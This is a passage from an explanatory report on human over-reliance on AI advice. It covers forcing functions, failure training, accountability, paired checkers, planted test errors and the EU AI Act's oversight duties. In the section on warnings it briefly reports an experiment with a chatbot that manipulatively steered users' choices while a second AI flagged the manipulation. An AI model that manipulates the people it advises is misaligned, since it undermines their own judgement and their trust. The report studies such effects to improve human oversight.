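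The reduction in over-reliance also depends on what counts as following the AI. The share of people who chose its wrong ingredient fell from 64% to 48%. But the share who followed it on both the ingredient and the replacement fell only from 30% to 26%, which could easily be due to chance.

### Why overall accuracy did not improve

Forcing did not raise accuracy over all the questions, although Buçinca and colleagues had predicted that it would. People with forcing did better when the AI was wrong, but the averages imply that they did slightly worse when it was right. On the questions the AI got right, people found the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and about 72% with ordinary explanations. Over 12 questions, forcing therefore led to about 0.6 more correct answers on the three the AI got wrong and about 0.45 fewer on the other nine.

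The 5-point loss is an estimate from rounded figures and may be due to chance. If it is real, the value of forcing depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose people behaved the same way with an AI that was wrong on only 5% of questions. Forcing would raise accuracy by 19 points on those questions but lower it by 5 points on the other 95%, so overall accuracy would fall by nearly 4 points. Forcing would then be worth using only if a mistake on a question the AI got wrong did at least five times as much harm as a mistake on one it got right. That is quite possible in medicine but may not be true elsewhere, which is a reason not to add forcing everywhere.

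Participants would have found the right ingredient 75% of the time by accepting every suggestion, far more often than any group did. Forcing therefore produced no complementarity, though it did reduce acceptance of wrong suggestions among people who were already rejecting many correct ones.

The experiment also can't show which design to use. The three designs did not differ significantly on any measure, but only about 44 people used each one and each person saw only three AI errors, so a fairly large difference could have gone undetected.

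### How people rated the designs

After each set of questions, participants rated the system on five-point scales. They found the forcing designs more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 vs. 2.64). With the forcing designs, they trusted the AI a little less (3.72 vs. 3.91) and were a little less keen to use the system often (3.62 vs. 3.78), but neither difference was statistically significant. They found the task equally difficult with both kinds of design, and harder without AI.

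Buçinca and colleagues summarised the ratings more strongly, writing that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. That claim rests mainly on correlations. Participants who trusted and liked the system less did better on the questions that the AI got wrong. But this does not show that a design has to be unpopular to work, because participants gave their ratings afterwards, and noticing the AI's mistakes may have lowered their opinion of it.

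Even a mild dislike could matter more at work than in an experiment that took 15 minutes on average. Participants could not turn off the 30-second wait. An employee who faced it a hundred times a day would lose 50 minutes and might well look for a way to turn it off, as the operators did with the dead man's switch.

### Who benefited

The researchers worried that forcing might mainly help people who already like to think hard, so they measured this trait, called need for cognition, with four questions and divided participants into a higher and a lower half. In the table, each cell shows the result with ordinary explanations, then with forcing. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

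| | Higher need for cognition | Lower need for cognition |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: found the right ingredient | 8%, 29%* | 9%, 26%* |
| AI wrong: chose the AI's ingredient | 77%, 57%* | 50%, 37% |
| AI wrong: right ingredient and ideal replacement | 2%, 11%* | 3%, 6% |
| All questions: found the right ingredient | 66%, 68% | 45%, 44% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.89, 3.56* | 3.93, 3.93 |
| Would use the system often (1 to 5) | 3.75, 3.44* | 3.73, 3.86 |

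Buçinca and colleagues concluded that forcing was more helpful to people with a higher need for cognition. But the two halves of the sample improved almost equally at finding the right ingredient, by 21 and 17 points. The evidence for a difference comes from the other two measures of performance on the AI's errors, where the change was significant in one half but not the other. That is weak evidence, because two similar effects can easily fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. Buçinca and colleagues did not report a direct test of whether the effects differed.

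With ordinary explanations, people who enjoy thinking followed the AI's wrong choice 77% of the time, compared with 50% for the others. The others more often chose a wrong ingredient that the AI had not suggested (38% compared with 16%), and they did not catch more of the AI's errors. So a low rate of following wrong advice does not always mean good judgement.

The ratings showed the opposite pattern to the performance results. People with a higher need for cognition trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones, while people with a lower need rated both about the same. Buçinca and colleagues suggested that people who are less inclined to think hard might therefore accept stricter forcing and benefit from it, but they did not test this.

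They also suggested using forcing only on the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision. That would save time and protect accuracy on the questions the AI gets right. But the system would have to predict which cases would benefit, and a deferral rule needs much the same information. If the system could predict them well, hiding the AI's advice on those cases altogether might work better. On the questions that the AI got wrong, participants without AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with only 27% for those with forcing.

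## Later tests of forcing functions

In the 2021 meal experiment, forcing functions reduced over-reliance but did not make people more accurate overall. Researchers have since tested forcing functions in tasks involving route puzzles, proofreading, psychiatric emergencies, chatbot conversations and AI-written plans. The results are mixed, and some of the positive ones are weaker than they first appear.

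### Partial explanations

Someone who sees only part of an AI's reasoning has to work out the rest to check its answer. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), Sander de Jong and colleagues tested whether such partial explanations reduce over-reliance. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. An AI suggested a solution each time, with a full explanation, a partial one or none.

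People relied less on wrong suggestions when they got a partial explanation than when they got none, and least when they got a full one. This is hard to explain if the effort of completing an explanation is what helps, because a full explanation leaves nothing to complete. A partial explanation also gives people more information than no explanation, so the information may have helped rather than the effort. To separate the two, researchers could give everyone the same partial explanation and ask only half of them to complete it.

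Full explanations probably did well here because they made answers easy to check, as the highlighted routes did in the maze experiments. De Jong and colleagues suggest using partial explanations in medical diagnosis. Even a full explanation seldom proves a diagnosis, so it is hard to predict whether full or partial explanations would work better there.

De Jong (2026) reports in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that participants also engaged with the forcing functions selectively, doing so when they felt able to solve the problem and otherwise relying on the AI. If that is typical, forcing functions have the least effect on the problems people find hardest, where they are also least likely to notice a mistake.

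### Biased advice in psychiatric emergencies

Vejandla and colleagues (2026) tested three forcing designs with 373 people who made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, none of the designs reduced the bias that the AI's recommendations introduced, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

Bias may be harder to catch than an ordinary mistake. In the meal experiment, people could see that the AI had missed the rice by looking at the plate. But a biased recommendation to call the police may look reasonable in each case, and people can detect the bias only by comparing recommendations for different groups.

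Changing the advice itself may work better. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people chose between medical and police help for someone in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions were unbiased. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the AI gave a descriptive flag instead of a recommendation, their decisions stayed unbiased.

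This resembles the icing experiment, in which wrong commands did more harm than wrong descriptions. A flag also takes no extra time. However, people who are less influenced by a wrong flag may also benefit less from a correct one.

### Questions about an AI's plan

Many AI systems now show a plan before they carry out a task, and people can accept a bad plan as easily as a bad answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing functions on such plans with 214 online participants. Each person reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. Three plans had planted errors that carried over into the drafts. One had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step, and one had irrelevant steps.

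After a first look at the plan and draft, people did one of four things:

- The control group clicked a button to proceed.
- The "assumptions" group picked a step and said what the AI had assumed in choosing it, either from a list or in their own words.
- The "what if" group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- The remaining group answered both kinds of question.

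Everyone then wrote feedback on the AI's work. Ghosh and colleagues counted it as over-reliance when someone accepted a plan or draft that contained an error.

The only statistically significant difference in over-reliance between groups was between the assumption questions, where it was lowest, and the "what if" questions, where it was highest. The table gives the main comparisons. Both measures of effect size, *V* and *r*, are 0 when there is no difference, and researchers usually call values around 0.1 small.

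| Comparison | Result | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance: assumptions and "what if" | Lower with assumptions | *V* = 0.19 |
| Accuracy of feedback: assumptions and "what if" | Higher with assumptions | *V* = 0.12 |
| Over-reliance: any questions and no questions | No significant difference | – |
| Felt helpful: both kinds and assumptions alone | Higher with both | *r* = 0.17 |
| Felt helpful: both kinds and "what if" alone | Higher with both | *r* = 0.10 |
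| Mental effort: assumptions and both kinds | Lower with assumptions | *r* = 0.12 |

If the average rate of over-reliance was between 20% and 80%, a *V* of 0.19 means a gap of roughly 15 to 19 percentage points, which would matter in practice. But the control group fell between the two question groups, so part of the gap may be due to "what if" questions increasing over-reliance. The experiment did not find a clear difference between assumption questions and no questions, so it does not show that assumption questions reduce over-reliance. The test also appears to have treated 285 answers from 95 people as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

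In a further analysis, which adjusted for the task and for differences between participants, the odds of accurate feedback were 55% lower with assumption questions than with none. Ghosh and colleagues describe this as consistent with the raw results, but it ranks the four groups in the opposite order. The effect of planted errors is also reversed, since people gave less accurate feedback on the flawed plans in the raw results but more accurate feedback on them in the model. One possible explanation is that accurate and inaccurate answers were swapped in the coding. If so, assumption questions more than doubled the odds of accurate feedback, and the case for them is much stronger than the raw comparison suggests. Confirming this would require checking the data.

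Even then, the benefit might come from extra information rather than from forcing. GPT-4o had written the list of possible assumptions for each step, with one decoy, so people in that group received more information about the plan. The "what if" questions used a fixed template and added no new information.

People found it most helpful to be asked both kinds of question, but this did not reduce over-reliance further. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that a second exercise divides people's attention too much, though chance could also explain the result. They write that people found "what if" questions more helpful than assumption questions, but the ratings did not differ significantly. Of 12 people who tried both kinds in separate interviews, six preferred the assumption questions and four the "what if" questions.

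The interviews show how a question can help. One participant skimmed the AI's draft and did not know how to start checking it. Prompted by the assumption question, they went back to a step in the plan and noticed that the AI seemed to assume it had information that was not in the source material. Others returned to source documents they had barely looked at. The control group did not get these questions, but had to rate the AI's work twice and write feedback, with a possible bonus for good feedback. Ordinary users do none of this, so the experiment may understate how much the questions would help in everyday work.

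### Warnings, pauses and questions

Forcing functions usually combine an interruption with a demand for a response. Poonsiriwong and colleagues separated the two in their experiment with the chatbot that steered people's choices. A second AI watched the conversation and warned some participants when it detected manipulation. Participants who got no warnings followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations. Those who got warnings alone followed 53.7%, and those who also had to reply to the warnings in writing followed 63.0%.

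Only the warnings that required no reply significantly reduced compliance. Compliance in the group that had to reply to the warnings did not differ significantly from that in the comparison group or the group warned without a reply, so replying may have weakened the warnings or changed nothing. With 150 people in five groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Teaching the other two groups about manipulative tactics before the conversation did not significantly reduce compliance, whether or not they had to respond.

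Presenting information gradually has not clearly helped either. *From Text to Trust* (2025) reports an experiment in which people predicted incomes and reoffending with an AI's advice and a language model's analysis. One version showed the analysis a piece at a time so people could reflect on each one. Accuracy, over-reliance and under-reliance did not differ significantly among the three versions tested. The pieces appeared in random order, so people may not have known which ones mattered most.

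Some designs that use questions have worked better. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study by Li and colleagues in which explanations with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and made people better at predicting diabetes. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite another, by Danry and colleagues (2023), in which people were better at judging arguments when an AI phrased its assessment as a question than when it explained it. A good question may help people see where to look, which a delay doesn't. But the "what if" questions also directed attention to a particular step and did not help, so it is unclear what makes a question good.

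### How forcing fails

People can click through most forcing functions without thinking, for example by picking the first option in a list of assumptions. *Who Does What?* notes that some research has found forcing functions may even worsen automation bias, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians.

People who do stop to think may lack the information they need. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues that cognitive forcing gets people to consider other options but gives them useful information about only one, the machine's recommendation. Suppose an AI diagnoses pneumonia but withholds the diagnosis at first. The doctor has time to consider a blood clot, but the explanation that follows covers only the evidence for pneumonia. To support the doctor's own hypothesis, the AI would have to give the evidence for and against a clot.

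Having people answer first creates a different problem, because they may become attached to their answer, whether it is right or wrong. Someone who never changes a first answer does not over-rely on the machine, but also gets no benefit from it. If the machine answers first, people may rely on it too much, so the better order depends on whether the person or the machine is usually right and on how willing the person is to reconsider.

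Forcing functions can also make people reject good advice. Most overrides in the *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* experiment were already mistakes, so a design that led to more overrides that were equally error-prone would have lowered accuracy.

### What an interruption alone explains

The computer scientist Jessica Hullman wrote in a blog post that findings about forcing functions tend to disappoint her. In her view, if people decide better just because they were interrupted, they weren't deliberating before, and the problem no longer seems hard. She suspects that the harder problems are those in which people reason deliberately but are guided by beliefs they don't examine. She also warned that a simple explanation based on stopping to think can obscure the different reasons people are thoughtless.

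She did not think this made the research worthless. An interruption may well improve decisions more than the alternatives, and it is better to credit the interruption than a new explanation that happened to come with it. A comment under the post, apparently also hers, proposes using forcing as a baseline. Researchers could measure the effect of a plain interruption to see how much of the problem is inattention, then test whether a more elaborate design does better.

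That is a good standard, and few of these experiments meet it. In the meal experiment, forcing recovered less than half of the lost accuracy, so inattention was probably only part of the problem. Ghosh and colleagues had no group that simply paused, but their "what if" questions, which took time and thought, did no better than a button. This suggests that an interruption alone would not have helped much on that task.

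### Effects over weeks

De Jong points out that researchers have mainly tested forcing functions in single sessions. Over weeks, people may start to answer the prompts automatically, as they do with repeated warnings. They may also come to reflect only when prompted, and lose the habit if their employer changes the software.

Long use could also have benefits that don't show up in a single session. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Gajos and Mamykina, in which people retained knowledge from an AI's recommendations only when they actively considered them. If forcing functions prompt that kind of thinking, they could preserve skills even when they don't improve immediate decisions. To find out, an employer could give the prompts to a random half of its staff for several months and occasionally test everyone without the AI or the prompts.

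### When forcing is worth its cost

The benefit of forcing is the number of the machine's errors it prevents people from accepting. Against that stand the right answers it leads them to reject and the time it takes. Let *e* be the share of cases the machine gets wrong, *g* the additional share of those errors that people correct because of forcing, and *r* the additional share of right answers that they replace with wrong ones. If a wrong final answer costs *L* and forcing takes time *t*, with both measured in minutes, the average gain per case is

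*e* × *g* × *L* − (1 − *e*) × *r* × *L* − *t*.

Suppose an office handles 1,000 cases with an AI that is wrong in 100 of them. Forcing reduces the number of wrong answers that staff accept from 60 to 40, but it also makes them reject 1% more of the 900 right answers and adds 20 seconds per case. It therefore prevents 20 errors and causes 9, so there are 11 fewer errors overall, for 333 minutes of extra work. That is about half an hour per error avoided, so forcing is worthwhile if an error takes longer than that to fix.

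The table compares this with using a better AI and with using a forcing function on only the 200 riskiest cases. It assumes that the office can identify those cases beforehand and that they contain 70 of the 100 errors.

| | Errors prevented | Errors caused | Time spent | Time per net error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong in 10% of cases, forcing on all | 20 | 9 | 333 minutes | 30 minutes |
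| AI wrong in 2% of cases, forcing on all | 4 | 10 | 333 minutes | No net gain |
| AI wrong in 10% of cases, forcing on the riskiest 200 | 14 | 1 | 67 minutes | 5 minutes |

With these values of *g* and *r*, applying a forcing function to every case reduces errors only if the AI is wrong more than about 5% of the time. Applying it only to the risky cases avoids slightly more errors on balance and takes a fifth of the time.

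The case against forcing with the 2% AI depends on treating all errors as equally harmful. Suppose that accepting a wrong answer leads to 500 minutes of corrective work, while rejecting a right one leads to an unnecessary 10-minute check. Forcing then saves 2,000 minutes and takes up about 430, including the time staff spend on it. Breast screening has a similar imbalance, because a missed cancer is usually much worse than an unnecessary recall.

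*r* is the least certain quantity, and it matters more as the AI improves. The averages from the meal experiment imply that it is about 5 percentage points. Ghosh and colleagues found the least under-reliance with assumption questions, but the difference from the control group could be due to chance. Detecting an increase in under-reliance from 5% to 6% would take roughly 8,000 right answers from the AI in each group, but their groups saw only 90 to 120.

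A delay can also matter more than its length suggests. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, give the example of emergency doctors, who need help that makes them both more accurate and faster. A 30-second wait could harm the next patient in the queue. De Jong adds a commercial obstacle: an organisation can switch to a competing product that gives the same advice without the delay.

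Designers could also vary forcing functions from person to person. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* identifies need for cognition as particularly relevant to how people respond to support. De Jong suggests that beginners may benefit when a system withholds its answer, while experts who can judge the answer directly may find this tedious. But an adaptive system has to assess its users' competence, and professionals may object to software that determines when they need to think harder.

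Forcing is therefore easiest to justify when a missed error does much more harm than an unnecessary check and the person has the knowledge and time to find the error. A plan that an AI will spend hours carrying out often meets these conditions, because a few minutes of questions at the start can prevent much longer repairs. Forcing is hardest to justify for quick, reversible decisions with an AI that is nearly always right.

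## Training, accountability and legal duties of oversight

A forcing function changes the interface people use to make decisions. Employers can instead train people differently, hold them accountable for mistakes, add a second person or test them with planted errors. Lawmakers often require a human to oversee the machine, which helps only if that person can catch its errors.

### Practice and the experience of failure

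Practice alone does little to reduce complacency. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* describes research in which an hour's practice did not reduce it. Having people vary which task they prioritised during training produced only a trend towards better monitoring. Practice with a machine that works properly gives people little reason to check it and may teach them not to.

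Letting people experience the machine's failures is more promising. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, used the simulated life-support system from Manzey's other experiments. They warned 24 engineering students that the automated aid might fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also failed to announce 2 of the 10 faults during training. All the students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which it missed two faults and later gave a wrong diagnosis. The results exclude one student who had not followed the instructions.

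| | Warned only | Warned and shown missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |

The groups differed on the first missed fault but hardly at all on the second, presumably because the other students had learned the same lesson from the first. The training let people experience their first failure safely. That could matter a great deal on a ship or in a cockpit, where a first failure may be fatal.

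The training did not help students catch wrong diagnoses. About 74% of them accepted the wrong one, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment, the same laboratory had shown students wrong diagnoses during training instead. Those students later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not look at the system more often while the aid reported nothing. Trainers therefore probably need to demonstrate each kind of failure they want people to catch. This is practical for an alarm with a few known faults, but hardly practical for a language model, which can be wrong about almost anything.

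More checking would not prevent every error either. Students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had checked more on earlier faults, opening 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who accepted it. But a fifth of those who accepted it did so right after opening every reading they needed to see that it was wrong.

Explaining automation bias to people has a smaller effect. Teaching students in Skitka's study about omission and commission errors reduced the commission errors, so the 2010 review's conclusion that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias is slightly too strong.

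*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends qualification standards for how well users understand a system. Such standards would help people who overestimate what a machine can do, but the students in these experiments already knew that the aid could fail.

### Flying by hand

Aviation regulators also want pilots to be able to fly without automation. In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, in training and on ordinary flights when the workload is low. The alert was advisory and let airlines decide how much practice pilots should get. Three years later, the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA would have difficulty determining how often airline pilots flew by hand.

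This kind of practice costs little because the flight is taking place anyway, but it does little to improve navigation and diagnosis, the skills in which the pilots in Casner's study were weakest. To practise those, pilots must fly without the flight management computer or with faulty instruments, which is safer in a simulator than with passengers aboard.

### Answering for the result

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether people rely less on automation when they are held accountable. The 181 participants had an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Those who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than those who were not. Accountability for speed or for a different task that competed for their attention did not help.

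An employer's choice of what to measure therefore matters as much as its decision to measure at all. A hospital that assesses radiologists on how many images they read per hour makes them accountable for speed, and should not expect them to check the software more carefully as a result.

The effect has been harder to produce in professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some airline pilots accountable in a simulator and found no significant effect on their performance, perhaps because the experiment added little to the responsibility pilots already feel. Regardless of group, pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But the researchers made this comparison only after seeing the results, and careful pilots may be more likely to describe themselves as accountable.

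Accountability may matter most when an automated aid is unreliable. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes an experiment in which 52 students used an automated decision aid to identify friends and enemies in simulated combat. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

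Telling people they are responsible is not enough. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports on research into software that rates job candidates. Emphasising to users that the final decision was theirs did not help, but giving them several ratings of each candidate instead of one overall score did. Users can ignore a reminder without consequence, whereas someone who expects to explain a decision afterwards has a reason to look for evidence while making it.

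### Does a second person help?

If one person catches 80% of a machine's errors, two people working independently should catch 96%. But people who know that someone else is checking may check less themselves.

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 people do three tasks in a simulated chemical plant, one of which was to check an automated system's reports against the raw data. Some participants worked alone, while others believed that a partner at the next workstation was checking the same reports and that only the pair's combined performance counted.

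| | Reports fully checked, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| Person working alone | 112 (78%) |
| Person with a partner | 85 (59%) |
| Pair combined | 125 (87%) |

If two people had worked independently and each checked as much as a person working alone, they would have covered about 95% of the reports between them. The pairs covered 87%. Their advantage over one person was not statistically significant, but the experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a real gain of that size. The automation never failed, so the results show how much people checked but not how many errors they would have caught.

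*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) compared people who monitored automation in pairs with people who monitored it alone. When people in pairs expected only the team to be assessed, they each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair together did no better than one person. When they expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as much as people working alone, and the pair did better than one person.

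A second person can help if someone checks what each of them does. Uber rarely checked its operators, so if it had kept two in each test car, they might have come to rely on each other as well as on the car.

### Planted test cases

An employer can't easily assess how well someone catches a machine's errors when the machine makes few of them. Airports have the same problem with baggage screening, because a screener may work for years without seeing a bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the FAA was about to introduce it at US checkpoints.

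Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe how threat image projection works. The software plants an image of a threat in the scans of between 1% and 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether it was planted. If it was, the screener examines the scan again without it, and if not, staff search the bag. The software records every hit and miss. EU rules require more training for screeners who find too few planted images, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

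Planting threat images also makes threats less rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people found a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contained one than when half did. They also decided more quickly that an image contained no target when targets were rare.

Planted targets can partly counter people's tendency to miss rare targets. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only one display in ten. When the researchers added 50 displays that all contained a T to the 250 ordinary ones, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, without more false alarms. The benefit seemed to come from making targets appear more common, since feedback alone did not explain it.

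The benefit did not extend to other targets. When students had to look for both T and O but all the planted targets were of one letter, they improved only at finding that letter. This may be because they looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted more often, without examining more of the display, as eye tracking showed in a further experiment. Failure training has much the same limit. An airport that plants mostly images of handguns may do little to help screeners detect an unfamiliar bomb, although earlier work with knives and guns suggests that planted images need not match the real threats exactly.

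Planted images measure screeners' performance fairly well when airports collect enough data. Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners over four years. Screeners' scores predicted how they did in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Each screener had to see about 100 planted images before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. That meant about 3,400 bags, because 2.9% of bags at that airport had a planted image. The usual advice is to aim for 90% when scores affect someone's job. By the researchers' formula, that would take nearly 400 planted images, or about 13,000 bags, and bonuses based on much less data would partly reward luck.

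The images must also look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 of them. About a third had a visible flaw or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto bags. Screeners could raise their scores by learning to spot bad projections instead of weapons, which would not improve security.

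An employer could plant errors in an AI's output in the same way, as Anthropic did with a dangerous command. Planted errors show whether a person notices something wrong, whereas cameras that monitor drivers record where they look. They can also make checking worthwhile for the checker. In the earlier example, a 2-minute check saved the checker only half a minute, because other people bore most of the loss. Suppose the employer plants errors in another 3% of cases, a check finds half of them, and the checker must do two hours of retraining for each one missed. A check then saves the checker a further 0.03 × 0.5 × 120 = 1.8 minutes on average, for a total of 2.3, which is more than the 2 minutes it takes.

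Planting errors outside airports has risks. The software has to reveal a planted error before anyone acts on it, so a hospital would need to correct planted advice before the prescription reached the pharmacy. People who expect planted errors may also reject more good advice, so an employer should count wrong rejections as well as missed errors.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and border control. Under Article 14, companies that develop such systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The measures have to suit the risks, the setting and how independently the system acts. As far as is appropriate, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

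- understand what it can and cannot do, and detect malfunctions;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output;
- interrupt it safely.

Article 26 also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act does not require a person to approve every decision.

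Awareness is the weakest item on the list, since wrong advice still misled Skitka's students and the doctors in Pakistan after training. But the Act also refers to interface design, so a developer could comply by making output easier to check or by adding a forcing function. Article 14 sets no minimum share of a system's errors that overseers must catch, so a company could provide all the listed abilities without knowing whether its staff use them well.

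The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with an exception for some police and border work. According to the Act's preamble, the system could log each person's confirmation automatically. The research on pairs implies that such a log would help only if someone used it to assess each person.

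None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules, such as toys and lifts.

### Green's objection

Ben Green (2022) argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policies and found that they assume people can recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests they cannot do. The policies then let an agency adopt a flawed algorithm that nobody would allow to decide alone, on the grounds that an official has the final word. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the developer can blame the official.

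The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs an impact. The crash in Tempe is a partial example. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber in 2019, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. But an attentive driver could have stopped in time, so she was not simply a scapegoat. Green's point applies more strongly to an official who reads every file carefully but has no way to tell which recommendations are wrong.

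Green would have agencies justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit both to public review.

There are still good reasons to keep people responsible for decisions. Someone refused a benefit may know that the agency's records are out of date, and needs a person with the authority to listen and change the decision. Overseers also catch some errors, even if they miss most, and an agency that removed them might run the same flawed system with no check. The accountability experiments suggest that responsibility can make people more careful, at least when they have the information to judge whether the machine is right.

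Green's first premise is also too sweeping if it means that oversight never works. How many errors people catch varies greatly with the task, their expertise and how easily they can check the output. This variation makes his demand for evidence more reasonable, because an agency cannot assume that a result from another setting applies to its own staff.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if the official is responsible for taking reasonable care and the agency is responsible for whether a careful official could have caught the error. Planted errors would provide some of the evidence about what officials can catch. If an algorithm is wrong in 10% of cases and officials catch a fifth of the planted errors, about 8% of decisions would probably still be wrong after review, even if officials never overturned a correct one. The agency would then have to defend using a system with that error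 rate, and could not cite the official's signature as proof that the system was safe.
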